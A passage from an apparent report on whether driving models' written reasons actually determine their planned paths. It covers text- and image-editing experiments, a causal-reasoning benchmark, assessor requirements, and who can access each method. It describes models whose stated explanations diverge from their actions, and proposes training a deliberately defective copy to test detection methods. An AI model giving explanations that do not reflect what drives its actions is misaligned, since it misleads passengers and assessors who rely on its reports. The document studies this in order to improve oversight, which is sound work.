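| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 scenes |

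Rewriting the decision in ORION's text had no more effect than a paraphrase did. AutoVLA's path matched the decision stated in its text in 93% of scenes, but deleting the text changed the path more than reversing the stated decision did. The text and the path probably agree because both depend on the same images and driving instructions, not because the text controls the path. An assessor who only checked whether the two agreed would greatly overestimate how much AutoVLA's stated reasons influence its path.

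Alpamayo-1.5 has the opposite problem. Its path responds to the meaning of the text, although the largest effect was only about a fifth as large as the effect of blanking the cameras. Yet the path ended on the stated side in only 46% of scenes, which is about chance. The test may slightly undercount correct small manoeuvres, since a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up on the right. But the typical end points for "left" and "right" were only a centimetre apart, and real nudges should have produced a larger difference.

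Manalu and colleagues also removed from the images the object that the model had given as its reason, such as a truck. The new text never treated the removed object as still there, but the path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated decision from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed almost the same.

If a model's planned path hardly depends on its text, the text does not explain the path, and another explanation is needed. The model's safety should not be judged by how closely it follows edited text, however. If someone inserts "the path ahead is clear" while a pedestrian is on the crossing, the safest model stops anyway.

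Other experiments had similar results. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) slightly changed the sideways position in a model's text input. The model still correctly wrote that it had to wait at a red light, but planned to move. In the NVIDIA experiment described in the section on ISO/PAS 8800, excess brightness moved a path by 32 metres without changing the written reason.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models in *CausalDriveBench*, which includes 7,285 questions about what causes a car's behaviour in real scenes. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, while random answers would have scored 45.8%. A model's score was almost unrelated to the accuracy of its paths (r = −0.1), but with so few models the true correlation could be between about −0.6 and 0.5. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, perhaps partly because the test counted answers in the wrong format as errors. In one scene, replacing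 its written reasons did not change its path. Manalu and colleagues' results are better evidence because they cover 349 driving events, and they show that the text has some influence on the path.

How much a model's written reasoning influences its actions depends on the model and on what one measures. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) studied a model for embodied agents, such as robots, that writes its reasoning before acting. Replacing the reasoning cut the model's score for navigation decisions from 72.14% to 11.84%, so the text largely determined those decisions. The error in its detailed paths rose much less, from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. A stated reason may therefore be a better guide to the general choice, such as turning right, than to the exact path, which determines how closely a car passes a cyclist.

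Some models are designed so that their written reasoning cannot affect the path. Manalu and colleagues excluded OmniDrive from their experiments for this reason. A passenger could not tell from OmniDrive's explanations that it computes its path without using them.

### What a passenger can accept and an assessor cannot

A passenger whose car brakes suddenly may only want to know whether something is wrong. "Stopping for a pedestrian" answers this well enough if there is a pedestrian and the car has stopped. It may still mislead the passenger into believing that the car reliably notices pedestrians.

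An assessor wants to use an explanation of one stop to predict what the car will do elsewhere. If the pedestrian caused the car to stop, the car is more likely to stop for a pedestrian on another street. But it may have stopped because it was already slowing down or because the vehicle ahead had its brake lights on. An explanation that mentions the pedestrian would then describe the scene correctly but give no evidence about what the car will do in the next one. The assessor can test this by removing the pedestrian from the images and, separately, the brake lights, and checking each time whether the car still stops.

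A manufacturer that wants to use written reasons in its safety case should therefore submit the results of such experiments. It could report how often the path changes when the named object is removed, how often it changes when the text is changed, and how often the car does what the text states. The assessor should choose the test scenes, and the manufacturer should report results for pedestrians and parked cars separately. A collection of sensible written reasons would be much weaker evidence, as would a collection of heat maps that highlight a stop sign.

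Even good results would not make the text a complete explanation. A model can stop because of a pedestrian and generate text that correctly gives this reason, but omits that the model would have kept driving if the pedestrian had worn dark clothes.

### Who can use these methods

Many of these methods require access that only the manufacturer normally has:

| Method | Access it requires | Who could use it |
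|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The network's internal numbers for many scenes; for changing a feature, the ability to alter them | The manufacturer, or others to whom it gives the model |
| Rerunning the planner on edited images | Permission to run the model on chosen images and see the path | An authority or outside expert with a test interface |
| CW-Net | The planner's insides, labelled data and retraining | The manufacturer; others can read the display |
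| Reading the stated reasons | The text | Anyone, including a passenger |
| Comparing stated and actual manoeuvres | Logs of the text and the path | An authority or crash investigator |
| Editing the stated reasons | The ability to insert text before the model plans its path | The manufacturer, or an expert with the weights |

Of the stronger methods, rerunning the planner on edited images is the most practical for an authority. The manufacturer can keep its weights secret and run the model on its own computers, as long as the authority chooses the images and can verify that the car uses the same version of the software. The authority would also have to supply the route, past motion and any other inputs. For a car with several cameras, it would have to edit every view consistently, as Manalu and colleagues did.

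Outside experts can do more when a company publishes its model. Manalu and colleagues could edit the reasons of all four models because the models' weights were available. But KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes that NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 1 without the 80,000 hours of training data or the training recipe. KE:SAI has published a smaller driving model with its full training recipe, which takes less than a day to run on eight powerful graphics processors. Experts could use this recipe to train a copy with a deliberate defect, such as ignoring pedestrians beside vans, and check which explanation methods find it.

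Results from a published model may not apply to the version used in a car. The licence for Alpamayo 2 Super lets carmakers and suppliers retrain the model and use their own versions commercially, and retraining can change how closely the path follows the text. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 differ only in their later training, but swapping in the decision from another scene moved the path by 0.07 metres in Alpamayo-R1 and 0.48 metres in Alpamayo-1.5. An authority would have to repeat the tests on the version the manufacturer wants to sell, and again after each update that retrains it.
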